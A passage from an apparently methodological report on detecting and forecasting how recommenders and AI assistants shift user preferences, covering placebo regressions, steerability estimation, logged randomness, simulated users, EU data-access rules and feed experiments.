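Here p_t is this week's price, c measures the association with last week's price, and d, the placebo, measures the association with next week's price. The regression has to include last week's price because prices often stay similar for several weeks. Without it, next week's price could act as a proxy for last week's, and a real reference-price effect would show up in d. Investigators should take their final estimate of c from a regression without next week's price, because this week's sales help determine that price and controlling for it can distort c.

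If d is clearly above zero and customers couldn't foresee the price, the algorithm probably raises prices when demand is strong. Whether c is wrong also depends on how long changes in demand last. If every surge ended within a week, the algorithm would raise the price after the surge, and the higher price would not predict later demand. A d near zero is reassuring only if its confidence interval is narrow. The algorithm may also take several weeks to react, so investigators should test prices further ahead too.

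The test is unreliable if customers anticipate price changes. If the app announces that coffee will cost more on Monday, customers stock up on Saturday, and high sales precede a high price even if the algorithm ignores demand. Customers may also learn to predict prices without an announcement. Hendel and Nevo describe a study of ketchup in which the chance of a discount depended on the time since the last one, a pattern that regular shoppers could notice. Investigators should therefore use unannounced price changes with no obvious schedule. Repeating the test with fresh food such as lettuce also helps, because customers can't store it for long.

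### Which instruments are credible

An instrument is a variable that affects past prices but is related to current sales only through them. It lets investigators ignore the price changes that the algorithm made in response to demand. Instruments are harder to find for past prices than for current ones, because shifts in demand and costs last for weeks, as do customers' memories.

- Random price tests are the most credible, provided that the company recorded when they happened and how it chose the prices.
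- Past wholesale costs are sometimes usable. A poor harvest raises the price of coffee without making people want more of it. But it also raises current prices and rivals' prices, so investigators have to control for both. News of the harvest may also lead people to stock up.
- Past prices in other cities are weak instruments if one algorithm sets prices everywhere, because a national advertising campaign would raise demand and prices in all cities at once.
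- Older prices of the same coffee are not credible, because customers may remember them and the algorithm may have set them in response to the same long surge in demand.

Even a perfect instrument for past prices removes only the bias from the algorithm's response to demand. A low past price can change reference prices, form habits and lead customers to stockpile all at once, and the resulting estimate combines these effects.

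### Matching explanations to patterns

The table shows what each explanation predicts for sales at full price after a discount, compared with sales without one. "New customers" are people who joined after the discount ended and never saw it.

| Explanation | Storable and perishable goods | New and existing customers | As time since the discount passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference price | Lower for both | Lower for existing customers only | Recovers as people forget the discount |
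| Customer mix (customers sorted by last price paid) | Lower for both among people who last paid the discount price | No gap for new customers until they have a purchase history | Gap grows, because steady customers buy again at full price and leave the low-price group |
| Habit | Higher for both | Higher for existing customers who bought during the discount | Fades, or lasts if people keep buying |
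| Stockpiling | Lower for storable goods, little change for perishable ones | Lower for existing customers who stocked up | Recovers when their stock runs out |
| Prices that follow demand | Lower for both if the algorithm discounts in quiet periods, higher if it discounts in busy ones | Same direction for new and existing customers | Lasts as long as the busy or quiet spell |

As in the switchback experiments, newcomers provide a partial check. If they also buy less after a discount they never saw, demand was probably already weak, unless they had seen similar discounts in other shops.

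Customer mix is the easiest explanation to rule out from sales records alone, if the records cover a long period and everyone saw the same prices. Without randomised prices, three ambiguities usually remain. If the algorithm adjusts prices to slow changes in demand, investigators can't separate those changes from slow changes in reference prices. For storable goods, they can't separate reference prices from stockpiling unless they know how much customers have at home. And if habit and reference prices push sales in opposite directions, investigators can see only the net effect, which may be zero.

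Randomising price histories deals with customer mix, but stockpiling and habit require further changes to the experiment. To limit stockpiling, the app can restrict everyone to one bag a week during the low-price stage and keep the limit until customers have used up any coffee they have left. To measure habit, it can add the group that sees dark roast at the top of the screen at the usual price, and compare how long the extra purchases last with and without a discount.

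## Estimating the effect without running the platform's experiments

Most of the methods so far need the company's cooperation because they assign users, markets or prices at random. Regulators and academics usually can't do that. They may have usage logs, perhaps only from volunteers, and have to find variation in them that they can use to isolate the system's effect. Synthetic controls can help if the company launched the system country by country, but not if everyone has had it for years.

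### When history determines the recommendation

Suppose the video service recommends one crime drama for every hour of crime drama that a viewer watched last week. A regulator wants to know how much these recommendations increase crime drama viewing. Viewers who get eight crime titles watch more crime drama than viewers who get three, but they also watched more the week before. Normally, she would adjust for this by comparing viewers who have the same history but got different numbers of recommendations. Here there are no such viewers, because everyone who watched three hours got three titles.

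Adjustment requires overlap, which means that viewers with any given history must have some chance of getting each set of recommendations. Without overlap, the data can't separate the effect of habit from the effect of recommendations. Suppose each extra hour of crime viewing in one week is associated with 0.7 extra hours the next. Habit could account for all 0.7 hours, recommendations could account for all of them, or habit could account for 0.5 and recommendations for 0.2. These splits fit the logs equally well, however many viewers are included.

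A real recommender uses more than one week of viewing, so the regulator has to adjust for a longer history, and close matches become rare. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows how quickly this happens with avocado prices and sales in two US regions. The paper divides prices and sales into two levels each and checks whether every sales history in the data occurs with a high price at least once. All one-period histories did, but 5 of the 31 five-period histories and 73 of the 145 nine-period histories did not. Those 73 histories made up 26% of the data.

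Even random recommendations can leave gaps in the data. The 2024 conference version of *Causal Inference out of Control* simulates a recommender that picks topics at random. After 751 steps, the data still contained no recommendation of the topic under study for 4 of the 27 possible histories of three ratings.

### Shocks to consumption in place of random recommendations

Cheng and colleagues get around the problem by modelling how users and platform respond to each other over time:

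consumption: x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

platform action: u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1})

Here x_t is what a user consumes in week t, such as hours of crime drama, along with any other relevant measurements. The platform's action u_t is, for example, the number of crime dramas it recommends after observing that week's consumption. The function f describes how past consumption carries over, and g describes the effect of the recommendations. The function h describes how the platform responds to consumption, and r describes how it sticks to its earlier recommendations. The last term, ξ_t, is an outside shock, such as an illness that keeps someone at home.

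Cheng and colleagues define the steerability of consumption as the average change in consumption if the platform took action u′ instead of u:

S(u, u′) = E[x_t | do(u_{t−1} = u′)] − E[x_t | do(u_{t−1} = u)]

The "do" means that someone sets the action regardless of the user's history. Under the model's assumptions, last week's consumption, x_{t−1}, captures everything that affects both the recommendations and the next week's viewing. The regulator therefore has to adjust only for x_{t−1}, but she still needs viewers who had the same x_{t−1} and received different recommendations.

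Outside shocks can produce such viewers even if the platform follows a fixed rule. Suppose half of last week's crime viewing carries over to this week, and each recommended crime title adds 0.2 hours. Each week, the platform recommends one crime title per hour of crime watched, plus half the number it recommended the week before. Ana and Ben start with the same history. In week 1, Ana is ill and watches a lot of crime. In week 2, she travels and watches less than usual, while Ben has guests and watches more.

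| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Crime titles recommended before week 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Hours watched in week 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Titles recommended after week 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Hours watched in week 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Titles recommended after week 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Expected hours in week 3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

After week 2, Ana and Ben have the same recent consumption, but Ana gets two more titles because the platform still factors in her earlier recommendations. The expected gap in week 3 is 0.4 hours, or 0.2 hours per title, which is correct.

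One shock wouldn't have been enough. With only the week 1 shock, Ana would have watched 4.6 hours in week 2 and Ben 1.8. Anyone else who watched 4.6 hours would have had the same week 1 as Ana, and so the same recommendations. With only the week 2 shock, everyone would have had the same recommendations after week 1, so viewers with the same hours in week 2 would have had the same recommendations again.

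Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two consecutive weeks are enough if the platform's actions respond to them. One shock can be enough if viewers' earlier recommendations differed in a helpful way, but nothing guarantees this. In the 2023 version, they claim that every such system has some starting conditions under which one shock fails, but in the 2024 version they claim this only for some systems.

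The proof also requires that shocks could move consumption to any level and that the recommender's past actions influence its later ones. If the platform used only last week's hours, Ana and Ben would each get four titles after week 2, and the comparison would fail. A regulator who knows how the recommender works can check this condition, whereas ordinary overlap is often impossible to verify.

Researchers have used outside shocks to study recommenders. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) searched browsing logs for these shocks instead of choosing a plausible event, such as a product's appearance on Oprah Winfrey's show, and then checking whether it had any impact.

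### Two estimators

The adjustment formula repeats the comparison of Ana and Ben across all viewers. The regulator groups viewers by their consumption in week 2. Within each group, she calculates average viewing in week 3 for each number of recommended titles, then averages across groups according to their size:

average consumption under action u = Σ (average x_t among viewers with action u and past consumption x) × (share of viewers with past consumption x)

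This estimator makes few assumptions about the shape of the effects, but it can't be computed if a group contains nobody who got action u. Cheng and colleagues used it in their simulated recommender to estimate one user's average rating when the system recommended a particular topic. When the recommender kept learning, the estimate came within a tenth of a star of the true value, even though they had adjusted only for the latest rating and simulated users remembered their last three recommendations. The result is encouraging but comes from one user in one simulation.

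Because the two-stage regression estimator assumes that all effects are linear and uses a longer record, one shock can be enough. Suppose only the week 1 shock happens, so Ana watches four more hours than Ben in week 1.

1. After week 1, Ana gets 4 more titles than Ben, and she watches 2.8 more hours in week 2. Each extra hour has therefore brought one extra title and 0.7 extra hours the week after.
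2. By the same ratios, a gap of 2.8 hours in week 2 should bring 2.8 extra titles and 1.96 extra hours in week 3. Ana actually gets 4.8 extra titles and watches 2.36 extra hours.
3. The unexplained 2 titles have brought an unexplained 0.4 hours, or 0.2 hours per title.

The unexplained titles exist because the platform carried over part of its earlier recommendations. This estimator always gives a number, even when its conditions fail, so a plausible result isn't evidence that they hold. For example, the ratios from week 1 wouldn't apply in week 2 if habit were weaker after heavy weeks than after light ones.

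### A trend that lasts

Both estimators assume that shocks are independent from week to week. For the adjustment formula, it is enough that the average shock in the outcome week is unrelated to the viewer's previous consumption and recommendations, but many real shocks violate even this weaker condition.

Suppose Ana watched more crime in week 1 because she had discovered a detective series on a rival channel, and her interest still adds an hour to her crime viewing on the service in week 3. She then watches 4.6 hours that week and Ben watches 3.2. The regulator divides the 1.4-hour gap by the two extra titles and gets 0.7 hours per title, more than three times the true effect. Ana's interest raised both her recommendations and her later viewing, so the estimate wrongly includes the extra hour in the recommender's effect.

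A trend would cancel out only if it affected everyone equally, yet Cheng and colleagues list new trends and economic shocks among the events that could supply the variation. Brief disturbances such as a broadband failure are safer. The regulator could also add each viewer's long-term interest in crime dramas to x, as Cheng and colleagues suggest for lasting habits, but every added measurement makes overlap harder to achieve.

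With a long record, she can partly check the model. If it is right, viewing from two weeks ago shouldn't help predict this week's viewing once she has accounted for last week's viewing and recommendations. If it does help, either shocks carry over from week to week or habits depend on older viewing than the model allows.

### Steering consumption without changing preferences

Even a correct estimate of steerability doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. Viewers also watch more crime dramas simply because the menu contains more of them, as in the earlier test-menu example.

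The carry-over function f combines tastes with habits and half-finished series, so it doesn't measure preferences either. The model also keeps f and g constant over time, so it can't represent a viewer who gradually becomes more receptive to crime dramas unless x includes some measure of her taste.

To study preference shifts, the regulator would have to add a measure of preferences, such as the share of crime dramas among each viewer's weekly picks from a fixed test menu. Steerability would then include the effect of last week's recommendations on these picks. An outside team could collect the picks on its own website from viewers who share their logs. The estimate would still cover the effect of only a single week's recommendations, which may be too small to detect even if six months of recommendations change people's tastes considerably.

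### Using the algorithm's own randomness

Recommenders and chatbots often choose their outputs partly at random. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) uses this randomness in place of outside shocks. For each interaction, the platform has to log, besides the usual data, an item it could have shown but didn't and the ratio between the two items' chances of being shown.

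Suppose the video service narrows its catalogue to two films for each viewer and then picks one at random. Some viewers get two crime dramas as finalists and some get two comedies. These viewers have no part in the estimate, because chance couldn't have changed the genre they saw. The method uses those with one film of each genre. If both finalists have an equal chance, the estimate is:

effect = average outcome (crime drama shown, comedy not shown) − average outcome (comedy shown, crime drama not shown)

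Each viewer takes part in an experiment on one person, which Athey and colleagues call a micro experiment. The recommender's criteria for picking the two finalists don't matter, even if nobody recorded them, because the choice between the finalists was random.

When the chances are unequal, analysts can use the logged ratio to correct for the difference. If the film not shown was a quarter as likely to be chosen as the film shown, the shown film had an 80% chance of being chosen (1 ÷ (1 + 0.25)). The table gives invented figures for 10,000 viewers with one finalist of each genre.

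| Viewers | Chance of the crime drama | Share who watch the crime drama if shown | Share who watch the comedy if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 crime fans | 80% | 16% | 13% |
| 5,000 others | 20% | 8% | 5% |

Showing the crime drama raises the chance that a viewer watches by three points, both among crime fans and among other viewers. A simple comparison gives 14.4% for crime dramas and 6.6% for comedies, a gap of 7.8 points, because most of the people who saw a crime drama were fans. The regulator can correct for this without knowing who the fans are, by weighting each viewer by one divided by the probability that she would be shown what she saw. The weighted figures are 12% and 9%, which gives the correct gap of three points.

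Athey and colleagues call the result a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect (C-TACE). It is the average effect of always showing the crime drama from such pairs instead of choosing at random. It does not hold the films' other features constant, so if the service's crime dramas are also newer than its comedies, the estimate includes the effect of newness.

The same approach works for AI assistants, which usually generate each answer at random from many possible ones. To study answers that agree with the user's opinion, an analyst can send the model the same prompt again and record whether the new answer, which the user doesn't see, also agrees. If the provider doesn't report probabilities, she can generate several more answers and count how many agree. These repeats must use the same model version, instructions and randomness settings as the original conversation. The approach doesn't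 work for a system that always shows the option it ranks highest, even if it logs the runner-up, because the runner-up had no chance of being shown.

### What outcome to record

If the outcome is whether a viewer watched a film she was shown, the method measures her response to a menu. Evidence of a preference shift requires a later outcome, measured with options that don't depend on what she saw. This could be a viewer's choice from a test menu a month later, or an assistant user's answer to a neutral question about the topic, asked outside the conversation. The estimate would include the effects of any later recommendations or answers that changed because of her first response.

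One film or one answer probably changes very little. If a single crime drama raised the crime share on a later test menu from 45% to 45.1%, detecting the change would take about four million viewers per group, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes. Adding up many micro experiments per person helps only somewhat, because luck alone rarely gives two similar people very different viewing histories. After 400 pairs with equal chances, for example, about two-thirds of viewers would have seen between 190 and 210 crime dramas.

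The same recommender picks both finalists, so the method also can't show how tastes would have developed under the previous recommender or without personalisation.

Existing public data often lack the information this method requires. *When Category Means Move* (2026) examines KuaiRand, a set of video recommendation logs in which the platform sometimes replaced a listed video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The part it analyses contains almost 900,000 views of random videos by about 27,000 users. Researchers can compare the random videos with each other, but they can't tell what a user would have seen instead, because the logs record neither the video that each one replaced nor its position in the list.

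### Checking observational estimates against experiments

Many observational studies have neither outside shocks nor logged probabilities, so they compare people who use a feature with people who don't and adjust for known differences. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, tested this approach on Twitter by comparing its estimates with the results of randomised experiments involving millions of users.

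They studied four features: personalised push notifications, personalised emails, the algorithmic timeline and a filter for low-quality notifications. In each experiment, the control group never had the feature. The treatment group had it by default, but between 1% and 10% of its members turned it off. For the observational estimate, they compared people in the treatment group who kept the feature with those who turned it off. For the experimental estimate, they compared the two randomised groups and corrected for people who had opted out. For example, if 5% opt out and the treatment group's average is 1.9 minutes higher than the control group's, the effect on those who keep the feature is 1.9 ÷ 0.95 = 2 minutes.

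In the experiments, the notifications, emails and timeline all increased the time people spent on Twitter. The observational estimates were negative in all three cases. For the quality filter, they correctly showed a drop in blocked strangers but overstated it by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Adjusting for up to twelve characteristics, such as account age, number of tweets and privacy settings, didn't fix the errors.

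The estimates were wrong even though a standard check showed that, after weighting, the two groups were similar on almost all measured characteristics. The people who opted out may have been unusually active users, or people who enjoyed Twitter more without personalisation. In either case, something the researchers hadn't measured affected both the choice and the outcome. Milli and colleagues see a "Catch-22" in which platforms offer such choices because nobody can model users' preferences well, but adjusting for the choices requires a good model of those preferences.

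These results are strong evidence against comparing people who chose a feature with people who rejected it. They don't test the methods of Cheng or Athey and their colleagues, which rely on other sources of variation. The experimental correction for opt-outs may not work in a preference study either, because it assumes that someone who turned a feature off behaves as if she had never had it. That assumption is false if her early exposure changed her tastes.

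### Experiments in volunteers' browsers

Outsiders can sometimes run randomised experiments without the platform's help by changing what volunteers see on their own computers. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly rearranges search results while people search as usual. Each rearrangement imitates an update to the search engine's ranking. They analysed tens of thousands of clicks.

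The experiment measures performative power, the extent to which a platform can change people's behaviour through its algorithm. The effect of any one rearrangement is a lower bound on this power, since the platform could choose a more effective one. *Performative Power* (2022) gives an example from an observational study of search ads, in which showing an ad in the first position instead of the second brought 0.0048 more clicks per impression. The average in second position was 0.0233, so the platform could raise clicks by at least 21% through position alone.

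Such figures can inform competition cases. For the European Commission's Google Shopping case, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a thought experiment in which 80% of a site's search referrals come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. Those positions then account for 56% of the site's search referrals. If losing them eliminated half of those referrals, a figure chosen here for illustration, the site's total search referrals would fall by 28%.

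People click more on higher results even if their preferences never change, so performative power over clicks is again a menu effect. To test for a preference shift, researchers could keep each volunteer's arrangement in place for months, then turn off the extension and show everyone the same test menu. The experiments on volunteers' social media feeds covered later use a similar approach.

Over several months, the platform would also learn from clicks on the altered results and use them to personalise the volunteers' pages, so the personalisation effect would return. The extension can rearrange only what the platform sends to the browser, and it doesn't work in phone apps. People who agree to install it may also differ from other users.

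### Data access under Article 40

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means that at least 10% of the EU population uses them each month. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 as a search engine, along with Roblox and Reddit as platforms. A conference talk summarised by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, attributed ChatGPT's search engine label partly to the lack of a DSA category for very large AI platforms.

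Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain the two kinds of access:

- Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers data that is already public on the platform. Researchers apply to the platform itself.
- Article 40(4), fully in effect only since October 2025, covers non-public data. Researchers apply through a national regulator and have to meet additional requirements.

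Even so, public data can be hard to get. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. They also describe a Berlin court's ruling of 17 February 2026 that researchers can enforce their right to public data in national courts. On 15 July, the Commission accepted X's promises to allow scraping, speed up its vetting and provide free access through its data interface. Samuel (2026) warns in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that the published details are too sparse to show whether access will improve.

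The methods in this section mostly need non-public data, and the legal route to it under the EU's Digital Services Act is still largely untested. Most of the companies designated under the Act have their EU base in Ireland, so many applications go to the Irish regulator. After the regulator published guidance in February 2026, the law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* that the regulator had not yet ordered any company to hand over data and had reportedly rejected one application. Even if the regulator approves an application, the company can ask for amendments, and the dispute may go to mediation.

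Applicants must show that their research helps to understand systemic risks in the EU. A study of whether a recommender changes what teenagers find acceptable probably has a better chance of approval than one about crime dramas. To use the method of Athey and colleagues, applicants should request the items the system considered but didn't show, the probability of showing each item, and the version of the algorithm. They should also ask for the results of experiments the company has already run. The company can only provide this data if it kept records, and Athey and colleagues note that production systems rarely log the probabilities.

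The data researchers do get may be incomplete. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies in which research interfaces left out about half of the content users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Volunteers can request their own data and donate it, but TikTok's exports often contain only links, which may later expire. The paper also points out that even complete logs don't record how a system affected people. An outside team that wants to detect preference shifts therefore has to recruit users, get their logs and measure their preferences itself.

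## Forecasting preference shifts before deployment

The methods described so far detect a change only after people have used the system, which may be too late. If a new recommender draws teenagers toward extreme dieting videos, a six-month experiment exposes the treated group to six months of harm. A company may also have too many candidates to test this way. Testing 50 versions of a recommender on 4,400 viewers each, enough to detect the earlier rise in crime picks from 42% to 45%, would involve 220,000 people, most of them using versions the company will never launch. Recommenders that learn by trial and error to maximise long-run engagement are even harder to test, because they would make their early mistakes on real people.

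Carroll and colleagues therefore propose forecasting the shift from data that a service already has.

### Learning how preferences move

The data show which menus each viewer saw and what she chose, but not her preferences, so Carroll and colleagues assume a rule that links preferences to choices. They use the formula from the test-menu example, in which an item's chance of being picked depends on its share of the menu and its value to the viewer.

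They make no such assumption about how preferences change. Many other models do. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), for instance, assumes biased assimilation, in which content pulls a viewer further toward what she already leans toward. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to learn the pattern instead:

1. The network reads a viewer's past menus and choices and outputs a belief about her next preferences, such as a 70% chance that she now prefers crime dramas.
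2. The choice rule combines this belief with her next menu to give each item a probability.
3. Training adjusts the network until the choices that viewers really made get high probabilities.

To forecast preference shifts, engineers let the new recommender pick a menu. They then draw the viewer's simulated choice from the predicted probabilities and add the menu and the choice to her history. The recommender uses this longer history to pick the next menu. Averaging many simulated futures gives the expected path of her preferences.

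An ordinary forecast starts from a viewer whom the old recommender has already influenced. To estimate what she would like if she had never used it, Carroll and colleagues add a network that infers her initial preferences from her later choices, then simulate how those preferences would have changed without the recommender. In their tests, these estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than ordinary forecasts.

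"Preferences" here means whatever drives the next choice. With real viewers, the network would probably count some new habits and beliefs as new tastes.

### Distance from a safe path

A forecast needs a comparison condition too. Carroll and colleagues compare the path under the new recommender with a "safe" path, one that they trust not to be particularly problematic. The distance between them is:

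D = sum over time of E[value of the chosen item by the induced preferences − its value by the safe preferences]

Take the earlier viewer who started out preferring comedy and ended up preferring crime dramas. The last column adds an invented safe path.

| | Value after three months with the new recommender | Value at the start | Value after three months on the safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
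| Crime drama | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An evening with a crime drama adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to the distance, and an evening with a comedy adds 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. If she picks crime dramas 80% of the time, the distance grows by an average of 0.26 per evening.

This distance can be zero even when preferences have changed. If she picked comedies on four evenings out of seven, the gains and losses would cancel out. The distance also leaves out her preferences for anything she no longer watches. If she watched only crime dramas, it would be 0.4 per evening whether she still liked comedy or had come to hate it. Engineers should therefore also look at the predicted preferences themselves.

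Carroll and colleagues use two of the baselines discussed earlier as safe paths. The first keeps starting preferences unchanged, and the second, which they call the natural preference shift, is the path preferences would take with a random recommender. A large distance from either is only a reason to investigate, since viewers may welcome the change.

Engineers can also train a recommender to stay close to both paths. With equal weights, the score for each recommendation is the sum of the three values in the table. A crime drama scores 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.7 and a comedy scores 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.9, so this penalised recommender favours the comedy. A recommender trained on engagement alone would favour the crime drama.

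### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested this approach on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The users started with similar tastes and drifted toward tastes that they expected their feed to satisfy. Users whose tastes fell in either of two regions chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Most users shown random menus drifted toward one of these regions, but the long-horizon recommender drove users to the other, where engagement was higher.

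The table shows each recommender's average score over a simulated run, calculated from users' true preferences.

| Value of chosen items by | Long-horizon | Short-sighted | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Natural preference shift | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 6.33 | 9.69 | 16.05 |

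The long-horizon recommender's total was 35% worse than the short-sighted one's, which was 40% worse than the penalised one's. The penalised recommender's first place is unsurprising because it was trained to maximise this total. The other two columns are more informative because they show that a company looking only at engagement would have chosen the system that moved users furthest from both safe paths.

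These totals assume perfect knowledge of users. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model both to train and to score long-horizon recommenders, the forecast totals were 7.17 without the penalty and 15.15 with it. The true totals were 3.36 and 15.52. The forecasts ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the forecast for the harmful, unpenalised one was more than double its true total. A large forecast shift is therefore a good reason for caution, but a small one is only weak evidence that a recommender is safe.

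The learned model also closely reproduced the natural preference shift, even though its training data came from other recommenders. But about 40% of the menus in that data were exactly what the random recommender would have shown, so a new recommender that behaves unlike any earlier one would be a harder test.

### Different preferences behind the same clicks

Clicks alone can't confirm the choice rule, because different explanations can fit the same clicks. At least two fit the earlier example, in which a viewer picked crime dramas 50% of the time from a balanced menu and 86% of the time after the recommender switched to a menu of eight crime dramas and two comedies.

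| Explanation | Odds of picking crime from the new menu | Crime share if the balanced menu returns |
|---|---|---|
| Choices follow menu share, and she has come to like crime dramas more | (8 ÷ 2) × 1.5 = 6 to 1 | 60% |
| Her tastes are the same, but a genre that fills the screen attracts more than its share of attention | (8 ÷ 2)^1.3 ≈ 6 to 1 | 50% |

Millions more clicks on the new menu wouldn't show which of the two explanations is right, but the explanations lead to different forecasts for any recommender that shows a different mix.

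Data from varied past recommenders can help distinguish between the explanations. If some viewers happened to get balanced menus again after months of crime-heavy ones, their picks would be evidence for one explanation over another. Temporary campaigns like the one Luo and colleagues studied also add variety to the data. Researchers can also offer viewers a balanced test menu deliberately instead of relying on chance.

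Even choices from a test menu can be ambiguous. Suppose a viewer's crime picks from a balanced menu rise from 62% to 73%. By the choice formula, the gap in value between the genres may have doubled from 0.5 to 1, or it may have stayed at 0.5 while β, which sets how closely choices follow value, doubled from 1 to 2. β could have risen because she now knows the catalogue and picks less at random. Adding genres that the recommender left alone, such as documentaries and sport, helps to distinguish the two explanations, because a higher β would also make her choices between those genres more lopsided, whereas a new taste for crime dramas would not.

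Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct preferences might be unidentifiable. They say this caused no problem in their experiments, which they attribute to the mathematical form they chose for the network's output. That form suited their simulated users, but nobody knows whether it would suit real ones.

They also gave the network wrong values of β. With moderate errors, its predictions stayed close to those of a calculation that knew exactly how preferences change. Larger errors made the results worse. A more accurate rule also predicted new choices better, so engineers can use prediction error to compare rules. But this check can't distinguish between the two explanations in the table, because both predict the same choices from the menus in the data. The experiment also changed only β and kept the rest of the formula correct.

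Even with the right choice rule, the data may fit several theories of how preferences change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) models three psychological effects. In mere exposure, people like things more after encountering them. In operant conditioning, their preferences shift toward whatever turned out better than expected. In hedonic adaptation, satisfaction returns to its usual level after a while. Suppose every crime drama the old recommender showed was excellent, and viewers came to like the genre. Exposure and conditioning both explain this. If the new recommender shows twice as many crime dramas but most are mediocre, exposure predicts the taste will grow, while conditioning predicts it will fade.

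### Checking simulated users against real ones

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate users, giving each simulated user a profile and a history. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes simulating the feedback loop between recommender and users as the primary method for studying long-term effects when live experiments are infeasible. The results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated users behave like real ones.

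Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *UserArena*, tested whether simulated users react to a change of system as real users do. They took two ranking systems that a large Asian shopping platform had compared in an A/B test and ran both on 10,000 simulated shoppers. Their own simulator, trained on real shopping sessions, came closest, reproducing 71% of the real difference in click rates. Four other simulators built for such tasks reproduced between 2% and 30%. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the difference, producing 158% and 215% of its real size. All seven correctly predicted which system would have the higher click rate, but the study covered only one A/B test and measured clicks. Zhao and colleagues leave preferences that evolve across sessions to future work.

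*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) examines how well simulated outcomes correlate with the results of a broader set of 55 real A/B tests of food recommendations. Correlation is useful for choosing among candidates, but it doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, asked language models to predict the behaviour of 200 users of the video platform Kuaishou from three months of logs. The best model scored 44.55, compared with 56.11 for human annotators on a sample of the tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Longer histories didn't consistently improve predictions, which is a bad sign for forecasting slow changes.

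The simulated users were also too active and too similar to one another. Among real users, the variation within one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people, compared with 0.7 to 0.87 times among simulated users. A study that used these simulated users to test whether a recommender makes tastes more uniform would start with a population that is already far too uniform.

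Simulated users can also change their minds for no reason. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared them with people who had answered the same survey questions twice, ten days apart. The real people switched sides on 8.1% of answers. Simulated users built by existing methods switched on 14.9% to 18.1%, although nothing had happened to them between the two answers. The paper's method reduced this to 7.4%. Investigators can guard against such false shifts by including a control group of simulated users who are not exposed to the algorithm, since false shifts should be just as common in that group.

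A control group won't help if the simulated users' activity level affects their apparent tastes. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* that simulated users set to browse more also accepted items that didn't match their tastes, and that their satisfaction scores rose with the number of pages they viewed. If a new recommender keeps such users browsing for longer, it can appear to have broadened their tastes.

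In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give simulated users three hidden states that change over time, calibrated against real interaction logs, to make them more realistic. This may improve predictions of behaviour. But the logs don't contain the hidden states, so matching the logs can't show that the simulated preferences are those of real users.

### Testing a forecast in the field

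There appears to be no published case in which researchers forecast how a new recommender would shift preferences and then checked the forecast against real users. Comparing a forecast with A/B test results validates its predictions of behaviour, which can be right even when its predictions of attitudes are wrong. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which the effects of AI conversations on attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) comes closer to testing a forecast of preference shifts by comparing how real and simulated people change their beliefs while talking with a persuasive AI, but each round lasted at most ten minutes.

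A company could test its forecasts during its normal A/B tests by recording, before each test, the gap it predicts between the two groups on a test menu six months later. Suppose it predicts gaps of 1, 3 and 6 points for three new recommenders, and the measured gaps are 2, 3 and 4. The forecasts rank the recommenders correctly, but they are off by 1 point on average. Guessing 3 points each time, the effect of the previous launch, would have been off by only 0.7. The company could use such forecasts to decide which recommender to test first, but not to predict how much each one will change people's preferences.

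## What experiments on feeds and AI assistants have found

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different social media feeds and then surveyed them, mostly about US politics. The surveys usually measure attitudes, meaning how favourably someone views a policy, a politician or a group. Attitudes are close to preferences, but they can also change because someone has learned a fact or come to believe a false claim.

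### Turning off the algorithm

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the default algorithm (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and a smaller amount of uncivil content on Facebook. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

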